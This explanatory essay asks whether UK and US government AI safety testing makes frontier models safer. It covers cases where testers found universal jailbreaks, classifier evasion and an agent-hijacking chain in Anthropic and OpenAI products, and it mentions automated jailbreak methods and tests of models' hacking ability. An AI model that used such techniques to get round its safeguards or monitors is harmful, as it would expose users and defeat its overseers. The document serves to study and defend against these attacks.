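# Does government AI safety testing make systems safer? Evaluation and assurance compared

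## What safety testing is, what assurance is, and who does the testing

In government AI safety testing, public bodies examine advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak protections. The two best-known testers are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which took a new official name in the autumn of 2026. Both concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and often test them before developers release them to users, which is called pre-deployment testing. Developers give the testers access by agreement and still decide whether to release the model.

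Engineers in older fields use separate words for testing a system and concluding that it is safe. The two are easy to confuse when a government has tested an AI model.

### Measuring a system and vouching for it

ISO/IEC Guide 51, which international standards bodies follow when they write about safety, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk, in the same guide, combines the probability of the harm with its severity. A model that can coach a novice through making a chemical weapon is a hazard. The size of the risk depends on further facts, such as who can reach the model, what a would-be attacker could do with its answers, and whether its safeguards hold. (Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help or acting harmfully: refusal training, filters, account bans.)

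An evaluation measures what an AI system can do, tends to do or fails to resist, under stated conditions. Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024) describes four techniques in an early account of its work. Testers put fixed sets of questions to a model and score the answers; on 101 microbiology questions, the accuracy of language models rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. In red-teaming, experts act as attackers to find weaknesses. "Uplift" studies measure how much a model would help someone carry out a harmful task, compared with existing tools such as internet search. In agent evaluations, testers give the model tools and a longer task to see how much it can do on its own.

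ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, the international standard on systems and software assurance, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds. The claim has to be about something more specific than a model in general. It could be, for example, that a particular version, offered to the public behind particular filters, keeps the risk of a chemical attack below a stated level. The grounds can include evaluation results, an analysis of the design, records from real use, and reasons to think that the test conditions resembled the real ones. A safety case sets out such grounds as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting.

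Certification adds a formal decision by an outside party. ISO/IEC 17000, the standard on conformity assessment, defines it as a statement by an independent body that something meets specified requirements. Certification therefore depends on having written requirements, and if those are weak, a certificate gives good reason to believe only that the system meets weak requirements.

Car safety rules show the difference between evaluation and assurance. A crash-test laboratory drives a new car at 56 kilometres an hour into a deformable barrier that covers 40% of the car's width, and sensors in the dummies record the forces. Suppose the driver dummy's head-injury score is 600. That result is an evaluation of this car at this speed against this barrier. Before the maker can sell the car in Europe, a national authority must approve it. The authority compares the score with the limit in UN Regulation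 94, which is 1,000, and does the same for brakes, steering, lights and much else. It also checks that the factory can keep building cars that match the sample. The approval covers only that type of car, and the maker has to go back to the authority if it later changes the structure.

In the United States, by contrast, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and the government buys some of the cars afterwards to check. ISO/IEC 17000 would class the manufacturer's statement as a declaration, because the manufacturer is vouching for a product it sells. In both systems, an approved car can still kill its driver, because approval means only that the car meets limits set in advance, based on some view of how much risk is acceptable.

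In these terms AISI and CAISI run the laboratory. Neither acts as the approval authority.

### From a flaw found to a risk reduced

Suppose that red-teamers discover a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across a whole class of harmful requests. On the day they write it up, the risk to the public is exactly what it was the day before. For the discovery to make anyone safer, a series of things has to happen:

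1. The tester gets access to the model, with enough time and information to examine it properly.
2. The tester finds the flaw and describes it to the developer.
3. The developer repairs it, or else limits or delays the release.
4. The tester runs a retest, to check that the repair works in the version users will get.
5. The repair lasts in the released product, through later updates and new features.

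A failure at any step in this series can leave the risk in the product people use. If testers have no access, the flaw remains and nobody outside the company knows about it. If testers miss the flaw, or the developer doesn't fix it, an attacker who tries the same method will succeed as often as before. If an update undoes the repair, the old risk returns. If nobody retests the repair, it may still work. But if it doesn't, the risk is unchanged and everyone involved believes it has been reduced, which is arguably worse than knowing about the flaw.

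Losses at each stage of testing and repair add up quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose testers get proper access to 80% of models and find a given flaw in 80% of those, 80% of the flaws they find get a working repair, and 80% of working repairs last. The flaw is then gone from the released product in about 41% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If retesting catches most of the failed repairs and raises the share of found flaws that get a working repair to 95%, the total rises to about 49%. That is a real gain, but retesting doesn't help with models that testers never saw or flaws they never found.

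There is evidence for each of these breaks. On access, Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* cited reporting from 2024 that three of four major developers had failed to give the institute the agreed early access to their latest models. Access was in dispute again in 2026. On finding flaws, the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says that red-teamers usually test each scenario only once. Quick automated tests take a few days and give low confidence, while the deepest investigations can take several weeks, and a developer close to a launch may not want to wait that long. The same post says evaluators have "a long way to go" before they could claim to draw out everything that a well-motivated attacker could. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may also change how the model behaves.

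Repairs may not last. The AI Security Institute lists several changes after release that could justify another test: an updated model, a new tool such as web search, a service that lets customers train the model further, or outsiders discovering a new way round the safeguards. Only the developer controls the first three, and nobody controls whether outsiders make such a discovery.

Testing might also reduce risk even if it finds nothing to fix, for example by deterrence. A developer that expects government experts to attack its safeguards has a reason to attack them first and fix what it finds. AISI evidently believes in this effect, since it calls independent evaluations a critical part of "incentivising best efforts at improving safety". It also keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, which should make it harder for a developer to prepare only for the test.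 It is less clear how strong the deterrent can be, because a developer that can decline the test, and release the model whatever the result, has less to fear than a carmaker that needs an authority's approval. The effect is also hard to observe, because a flaw that a developer quietly fixed beforehand won't appear in the tester's report.

Testing can also improve safety by informing government. Officials who know what models can do may write better rules, warn the operators of power grids or hospitals, or decline to buy a product. CAISI has a memorandum with the General Services Administration to support AI evaluation during federal procurement, according to NIST, its parent agency. CAISI has also assessed several Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. The developer can't fix every downloaded copy, so the benefit of testing these models has to come from what people other than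 the developer do with the results.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit it hosted at Bletchley Park. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a state body set up earlier that year. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, states its mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The case for a public tester was that most evaluations of the strongest models took place inside the companies that built them, developers had no common standard of quality, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some questions about weapons also require secret knowledge that only governments hold.

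The institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 and kept its initials. It is a research organisation inside the same ministry. It had about two dozen researchers in early 2024 and now reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in funding a year. Its staff test leading models before and after release. They study how far AI can assist cyberattacks, how well safeguards prevent misuse, whether models behave as their developers intend, and whether a model could copy itself or evade human control. Earlier descriptions of the work also emphasise chemical and biological misuse.

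The institute has been unusually plain about what its results mean. Its founding paper states that the institute "is not a regulator", that it will not determine government regulation, and that its evaluations may be unable to "assure that safeguards are effective". In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute repeated that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe". It described its role as a "secondary check" and said that it gives developers feedback without any warranty of accuracy and bears no responsibility for their release decisions. *Early lessons* suggests a reason, which is that the science is "too nascent" for independent evaluations to work as certification, by which it means confident assurances that a particular system is safe.

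These statements date from the institute's first year or so, when it was a fraction of its present size, and a larger institute with better methods might judge the science differently. But it still describes itself as a research body that informs governments and supports developers' decisions, and it doesn't mention approving anything.

The institute's first published results, from May 2024, show what the disclaimers mean in practice. It found all five publicly available models it tested highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. Computer Weekly reported that it declined to name the models or the companies. The finding was a useful warning about the industry, but readers could not find out whether any of the developers had fixed anything or whether anyone had checked again.

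The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies the social effects of data and AI, drew a harsher conclusion that same month. It pointed out that AISI could neither block the release of an unsafe model nor attach conditions to a release, and argued that testing means little without a legal power to approve products before they reach the market. It also doubted that laboratory tests of a model could establish whether products built on it are safe in real conditions. AISI agreed with much of this second point, acknowledging that users might interact with models in ways its tests had not anticipated. The two disagree more about legal powers. AISI defends the voluntary arrangement by saying it can act as a "constructive partner" whose advice developers use to strengthen their safeguards. One can check case by case whether developers do this, and if they mostly do, the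 lack of a veto matters less than the Ada Lovelace Institute feared.

### The US centre, and its three names

The American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, began within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency, after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. According to NIST (2024), it was to develop testing, evaluations and guidelines that would help "accelerate safe AI innovation". In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It remained within NIST, according to a Department of Commerce statement.

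The centre's third name came from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). According to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026), the order gives the new term the definition that US law already gives to AI, and it exempts old rules, contracts and grants. By 28 October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described the centre as "recently renamed", and NIST's web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, confirms the new title.

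CAISSI, with two S's, is the centre's current official name, but the older form, CAISI, is still in use. NIST's page lists the centre's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 under "CAISI", and most of the centre's work published in 2025 and 2026 came out under that name. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported in December that some agencies were also still using the term "AI".

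The renaming seems not to have changed the centre's mandate. NIST describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial systems. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, including for hidden malicious behaviour. The centre must also represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, a duty that fits a little awkwardly with testing. NIST's list of tasks gives it no power to license a model or stop a release.

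The centre has a weak legal basis because it exists by decision of the executive branch, which has already remade it once. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in late June 2026 the science committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding. Other federal bodies also have a say over frontier models. The section on "secure frontier model deployment" in the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and gives NIST a consulting role.

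Access depends on agreements, as it does in Britain. The institute signed its first ones, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in 2026. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reported that these cover testing before release, assessments after it, and research on AI security. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) added that the government had renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives. A later Secretary could presumably renegotiate them again. The British and American bodies have also run joint tests, both before and after the American one was renamed.

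### Telling a test result from a safety claim

Companies and governments publish many documents about AI safety, and the titles are a poor guide to their contents. Seven questions help to sort them. The table answers these questions for a European vehicle approval and an AISI evaluation, using AISI's own early statements for the latter.

| Question | European vehicle approval | AISI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
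| What exact claim does it make? | This type of car meets the listed regulations | The model showed certain abilities or weaknesses under test |
| For which version and use? | The approved type, on public roads | The version that AISI received; no particular use |
| Against what threshold? | Limits in the regulations, such as a head-injury score of 1,000 | Usually a comparison with people or other models; AISI had only begun work on thresholds |
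| On what evidence? | Set tests, plus checks on the factory | Question sets, red-teaming, uplift studies and agent tasks, with some details confidential |
| Checked by whom? | An authority independent of the maker | AISI, which is independent of the developer |
| Valid until when? | Until the design or the rules change, or the authority withdraws it | No stated period; AISI calls its results a "snapshot" |
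| Who answers if it is wrong? | The maker, under the authority's supervision | AISI gives no warranty, and the developer is responsible for the release |

A document that answers all seven questions may still be wrong, but readers can see which parts to challenge. A document that leaves several unanswered only reports a measurement, whatever its title. AISI's weakest answers concern the threshold and the period of validity. Without a threshold, readers can't tell whether a result is good or bad enough to matter for a decision. If the result has no end date, people may keep citing it long after the developer has replaced the model.

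The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) maintains that safety claims for AI systems "still rely entirely" on evaluations by the companies themselves or by outside assessors whom the companies select. The fact that two governments run their own tests does not clearly contradict this, because AISI expressly declines to claim, based on its results, that a system is safe. Such claims, when made, usually come from the developer, who may cite the government's test as support.

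A test result can leave open whether a model is safe to release. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, developed with the US centre, on topics that have both beneficial and harmful uses. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. In most cases they answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous. Scale did not try to set a score above which a model would be too dangerous to release. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the analysis and the policy decisions have to come from the government.

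## The 2025 tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards

On 12 September 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, each published an account of flaws that AISI and CAISI had found in their products and the repairs that followed. These are the best-documented cases of a developer repairing flaws that government testers found in its AI system.

Most of the testing concerned safeguards against misuse. Both companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and use other AI systems to read conversations and block harmful ones. Anthropic's version, called Constitutional Classifiers, sorts text into harmful and harmless. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the classifiers cover a narrow range of topics related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic assumed that an amateur would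 need dozens of good answers over weeks or months to build such a weapon. It therefore worried most about universal jailbreaks, which could reliably get those answers from the model.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a document on the product's tests and protections, describes a similar arrangement for biology. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then judges whether the user may see the answer. OpenAI also bans people who try to use the product to create a biological threat.

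### The access that testers received

The government testers started with much more information than an attacker on the internet, who has to learn about these safeguards by watching what they block. The table draws on Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). The Anthropic column covers both institutes, and the OpenAI column covers AISI's work on biology.

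| Kind of access | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased safeguards | Prototypes, then newer versions as the company improved them | Prototypes |
| Reduced protection | Models ranging from wholly unprotected to fully protected | Models without certain guardrails; selected layers and account bans switched off |
| Internal documents | Safeguard design, known weaknesses, detailed content rules | Safeguard design, policy on biological misuse |
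| A view of the safeguards at work | The classifiers' scores | The written reasoning of the monitoring models |

Each of these saves the tester time. A member of the public whose message fails learns only that something blocked it, while a tester who can see the classifier's score knows whether the attempt came close. With some layers switched off, testers can find out whether an inner layer would hold if an outer one failed. Jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse, and testers can measure by how much if they have an unprotected model for comparison. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic paper, reports this comparison for two attacks on Claude Opus 4. The model's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under the other.

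The AI Security Institute (AISI) confirmed in a short statement, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, that both companies had provided in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards. Such access was unusual. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the government tests as examples of deeper access in a field where outsiders often get only the ordinary interface, and even that at the developer's discretion. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), outside evaluators had not yet tried even deeper "white-box" access, which lets them inspect a model's internal workings, on any closed commercial model.

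### Anthropic's patches and its redesign

Both institutes examined several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic doesn't say which weaknesses were found before release and which after, so readers can't work out how many reached the public.

Anthropic's response depended on the weakness. It patched the flaws that had let hidden instructions mislead its early classifiers, and it improved its detection and filtering after testers got through by disguising harmful requests or answers. It restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak that concealed harmful exchanges, because it thought related attacks would still work after a patch. The testers had also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. In September 2025 Anthropic was still using that result to improve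 its defences, so at least one of the listed findings was not yet fully addressed.

In its May 2025 report, Anthropic estimated that it could often patch its classifiers within one to ten days, while a new architecture would take weeks to months. To test how well patching works, it split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming by date and trained a classifier on variations of the older half. The success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the false alarm rate on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic also expected some future attacks to get around such patches entirely, which is the argument for a new architecture.

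Cunningham and colleagues describe a redesign of this kind. The earlier system used one classifier to check the user's request and another to check the model's answer on its own, so it could miss a harmful meaning that was clear only from the two together. In the new design, a single classifier checks the answer alongside the request. The researchers invited people to attack both designs using eight test questions. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the old design in 695,000 queries and 2 in the new one in 226,000, about half as many per query. Four attacks on the old design drew answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work, compared with one attack on the new design, which took 100 hours.

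The new design did better, which is encouraging, but the counts are small. If the two designs were equally strong, the new one would do at least this well by chance about one time in four. A later production version combined the new approach with screening that needs less computing power. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in it in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, and nobody found a universal jailbreak in that exercise. Expert red-teamers working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

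The government testers likely prompted this redesign, though that is an inference. The weaknesses that led to the redesign closely resemble some of those in Anthropic's September account, and the researchers thank AISI, CAISI and the non-profit FAR.AI for red-teaming various versions of the system. But they attribute the discovery of the weaknesses to "our additional testing" and don't credit either government with a specific finding.

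### CAISI and the ChatGPT Agent flaws

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent on 17 July 2025. It can browse websites and run programs on a user's behalf, so an outsider who takes control of it can act with the user's permissions. The user may therefore be the victim of an attack, rather than the attacker as in a jailbreak.

CAISI found two vulnerabilities that, under certain circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other security measures would block their use. After further analysis, its team combined them with an agent hijacking attack, in which malicious content diverts the agent from the user's instructions. The full attack worked about half the time, which is a high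 rate for an attacker who can try again or target many users.

OpenAI says that CAISI reported the attacks immediately and that OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Few repairs in this field have such a clear sequence of events. CAISI's staff needed expertise in both conventional software security and AI to find the flaws, and they used ChatGPT Agent itself to help.

CAISI found both flaws in ChatGPT Agent after its release, although people sometimes treat government testing as a way to catch flaws beforehand. CAISI had early access and used it to learn how the system was built, but it attacked the released product, so customers were using a version with both flaws until the repair. OpenAI doesn't report whether CAISI retested the repaired product or whether anyone else had already exploited the flaws.

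### AISI's work on biological misuse

AISI's work with OpenAI on biological misuse began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations so that AISI could follow up on its findings.

Before ChatGPT Agent's release in July, AISI found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing. It started with an older model, o3, and an earlier set of safeguards, but the attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. In the system card, OpenAI reported that it had patched all seven by launch and would give AISI the updated system for further testing.

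By the end of the summer AISI had submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI's engineers to change the product, and others led the company to change how it enforced its policies or to train its classifiers further. AISI also tested the product from end to end and found configuration gaps that let harmful material enter or leave without passing through moderation. A test of the model alone would probably have missed these. OpenAI also began to measure its monitoring system against a collection of AISI's universal jailbreaks, a check it can in principle repeat whenever the system changes.

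According to OpenAI, AISI believes the collaboration "substantially strengthened" the safeguards. Towards the end, a universal attack that evaded the whole system required sophisticated techniques, and developing one triggered many moderation flags.

AISI could still find such an attack. OpenAI disclosed in the GPT-5 system card that one of AISI's jailbreaks evaded every layer of protection and "is being patched". It released the model before the patch was finished, reasoning that an ordinary user who tried to develop the same attack would have triggered numerous flags and eventually lost their account.

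AISI's testers could not confirm that themselves, because OpenAI had switched off bans for them. But OpenAI had run a small test of its enforcement before the ChatGPT Agent launch. It sent two days of red-team traffic through the normal review process, and staff identified and banned every red-teamer active in that period. This is decent evidence that the company can catch people who attack openly for hours. Attackers who spread their work over many accounts are harder to catch. OpenAI says it has measures against this, but it didn't publish a test of them.

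### Continuing work and single tests

OpenAI concluded that continuing collaborations "can go deeper and yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations". Anthropic reached much the same view, and at critical times it kept in daily contact with the testers. Continued work lets testers build on what they know, as CAISI did when its attack on ChatGPT Agent drew on what its team had learned about the system weeks earlier. In a second round, testers can also attack the repairs and find out whether the developer fixed only the exact example in the report.

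Attackers also improve, and a one-off test in the summer of 2025 could not have included their later methods. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described an automated method that had produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers and GPT-5's input classifier, both of which had held up well against earlier automated attacks. AISI told the companies before it published and withheld some details. It reported that both companies had developed specific countermeasures, which it was helping to test. Because the method needed hundreds of thousands of queries, AISI advised developers to look for suspicious patterns across many conversations instead of judging each conversation alone.

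Testing shortly before launch can also come too late to prevent some harms. METR, a non-profit that assesses catastrophic risks from AI, examined GPT-5 before release for risks such as sabotage of AI research and found them unlikely. But according to the OpenAI system card, METR noted that if it had found a serious risk, the best moment to act would already have passed, because a model can cause some kinds of harm while only the company's own staff are using it.

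Long collaborations take up a lot of expert time, and a public institute can't hold weekly meetings with every developer. Testers who spend months improving a system alongside its makers may also find it harder to judge the result impartially, which would be a reason to have a different team do the final check. Neither company discusses this problem.

### How much the accounts prove

Nearly all the detail comes from the two companies. AISI's September statement refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings, and so does NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), which credits CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements". Press coverage added little evidence. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* mostly repeated the posts, and wrongly reported that OpenAI's engineers, rather than CAISI's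 team, had at first thought the ChatGPT Agent flaws were harmless.

The best confirmation from the testers' side is *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk given that December by a member of AISI whose team did much of this work. Davies described finding, reporting and helping to fix a number of attacks with both companies. He said some safeguards had become much harder to break, though his team had still broken every model it tried. He attributed the improvement mainly to the companies' effort and investment, and did not claim credit for AISI.

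That does not show what the companies would have done without government testers, since there is no comparison group. OpenAI had more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards, and Anthropic was paying outsiders up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. Either company might have found the same flaws a little later. OpenAI can also act quickly without a government report. Townsend reported in SecurityWeek that OpenAI fixed another agent flaw within days of hearing about it from the private firm Zenity in June 2026.

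Other outsiders have found developers less responsive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers dispute how severe a finding is, decide alone when to fix it, and don't guarantee that they will. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Weekly meetings between government experts and a company's engineers look valuable by comparison.

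The value of the meetings is hard to separate from the character of the companies that agree to them. In August 2026 *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported many universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none in the Anthropic and OpenAI models it tested. Government testing may have contributed to that gap. But companies that invite testers in probably also spend heavily on safeguards, in which case the gap would exist anyway.

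The testers had privileged access, and OpenAI points out that some of the flaws AISI found would have been much harder for a real attacker to reach. Fixing them may therefore have prevented less harm than one would expect from the number of reports. The findings still matter, because AISI's automated method of 2026 needed no inside information about the classifiers, only a great many attempts on accounts that were safe from bans.

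Knowing that a repair works does not show how much it reduces harm. Measuring that would require knowing how often people try to misuse the models for weapons, how often they succeed, and how much the models' answers help them. Anthropic concedes that nobody can yet quantify this risk from solid real-world statistics. Counting repaired flaws is a poor substitute because flaws differ so much. In 2026, Anthropic wrote that there was still no agreed framework for describing a jailbreak's severity, and it offered a draft of one for cybersecurity.

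The improvements were also narrow. Davies described a model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. SC Media reported that at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5 after its release. Those claims did not necessarily contradict AISI's favourable view, which covered only the biological safeguards.

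Defenders of the testing can reply that the companies, besides praising it, admitted to specific and embarrassing flaws and named what they changed. Anthropic rebuilt a defence it could have patched, which by its own estimate took weeks or months of work. AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards repeatedly while OpenAI was repairing them, and judged that they had become substantially stronger. AISI has some interest in a success story too, but it has also kept publishing new ways to break the same companies' products, which a tester captured by those companies would not do.

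This reply is convincing about the developers' behaviour, especially in the case of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's own checks had missed two flaws that reached the public, and the company removed them within a business day of hearing from CAISI. Without that report, the flaws would have remained until someone else found them, and that person might not have told OpenAI.

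## GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6: flaws found in testing and the decision to release

In 2026 OpenAI twice released a model after AISI had broken its safeguards against use in cyberattacks. A configuration problem kept AISI from checking the repair to GPT-5.5, which was released in April. AISI attacked GPT-5.6 in several rounds before its July release and found universal jailbreaks in every round. Both models were also better at hacking than their predecessors, which made a jailbreak more useful to a criminal.

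### GPT-5.5: a repair that AISI could not check

AISI tested two versions of GPT-5.5 before release, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). One closely resembled the version OpenAI meant to launch. The other refused fewer requests, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do.

On AISI's short expert-level tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GPT-5.5 succeeded 66.7% of the time with one attempt and solved 90.5% of the tasks with five. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and 71.4%. The margins of error ran from 13 to 20 percentage points, so these figures alone don't prove much of an advance. AISI later published a figure of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, just ahead of 68.6% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

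A longer test produced more worrying results. AISI runs "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps, which would take an expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts. GPT-5.4 had never completed it, and AISI described GPT-5.5 as the second model from any company to finish one of its ranges. AISI judged that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once inside. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and GPT-5.5 failed on another range that imitated an industrial control system.

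The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported AISI's view that hacking abilities increasingly come as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, a developer can't leave hacking out of a strong model, and has to restrict who may use the model or what they may use it for. Anthropic had restricted who could use Mythos Preview by keeping it from the public. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to everyone but restricted its use, training it to refuse malicious requests and adding monitors to block harmful answers. Vetted security professionals could apply for more permissive treatment through OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

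AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak against these safeguards. It got the model to give forbidden answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model used tools. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI had a "configuration issue", and AISI could not verify that the final configuration worked.

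OpenAI doesn't explain what the issue was, or why it launched before AISI could test a corrected version. The issue may have been an ordinary mistake made close to a deadline. Outside red-teamers had also attacked the cyber safeguards, and the launch configuration blocked every serious jailbreak that OpenAI had verified from those campaigns. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of these jailbreaks resembled the one AISI found. The results are decent evidence that OpenAI had dealt with the attacks its other testers found, but much weaker evidence that it had dealt with AISI's.

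### GPT-5.6: jailbreaks in every round

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 in late June 2026 as a family of three models, with Sol the most capable. At first only a small group of approved partners could use it. Mascellino (2026) reported in *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access* that the US government had requested this arrangement. General release followed on 9 July.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives AISI's results for Sol alongside new results for GPT-5.5. Sol completed the 32-step company attack in seven of ten attempts, against two of ten for GPT-5.5. Ten attempts is a small sample, but if the two models were equally able, a gap this large in Sol's favour would arise only about 3% of the time. Sol did not finish a second range, which had antivirus software on every machine, though it reached step 21 of 23 in three attempts. In April, AISI had said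 that GPT-5.5's result "may indicate" an ability to attack small, weakly defended networks. It now said that Sol could attack such networks if given access and told to do so.

OpenAI had also tested the safeguards much harder. Its automated searches for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on one A100 chip. Four private red-teaming organisations had access from 3 June, and OpenAI reports that it mitigated all the problems they found before launch.

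Over several rounds, AISI reported jailbreaks to OpenAI, which changed the system in response. As in 2025, AISI's testers could read OpenAI's rules and the monitoring model's reasoning. They could also see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. In every round they found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours. Some of these let the model complete long tasks that involved finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them. Unlike many jailbreaks, they also appeared not to reduce the model's skill.

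By launch, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported. AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones. OpenAI published both statements in the same paragraph of the system card and released the model.

As of late October 2026, AISI had not posted about these safeguard tests on its blog, so the public account comes from OpenAI. The unflattering parts are easy to believe because OpenAI had little reason to make AISI's findings sound worse than they were. The effect of the mitigations is harder to judge because OpenAI gives no figures for how they performed against AISI's attacks.

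The two cases broke down at different steps between finding a flaw and reducing the risk:

| Step | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Held | Held, with a detailed view of the safeguards |
| Finding the flaw | Held: one universal jailbreak in six hours | Held: universal jailbreaks in every round |
| Repair | OpenAI changed the safeguards, with unknown effect on AISI's attack | OpenAI mitigated the reported attacks, but AISI expected similar ones |
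| Retest | Failed: AISI could not verify the final configuration | Held between rounds; OpenAI reports no AISI check of the last repairs |
| Lasting protection | Unknown | Doubtful, given AISI's expectation |

The clear failure with GPT-5.5 was in retesting. For GPT-5.6, the retests worked as intended and showed that the repairs were too superficial.

### Repairing one attack and removing a weakness

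A developer can block a reported jailbreak without fixing the weakness that made it possible. Suppose a building's guard admits anyone in a delivery uniform, and an impostor gets in. The owner can tell the guard to turn that man away, or can require every visitor to show a pass. Either measure would stop him from getting in again, but only the pass requirement would do much to stop other impostors.

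An OpenAI experiment shows how well repairs can work against a single attack. The company took the best universal jailbreak from its automated search and used it on CyberGym, a large set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without a jailbreak. With an early version of the safeguards switched on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and after further mitigations it succeeded on none. OpenAI notes that the last figure is "for this attack", and AISI's experts meanwhile kept finding other attacks.

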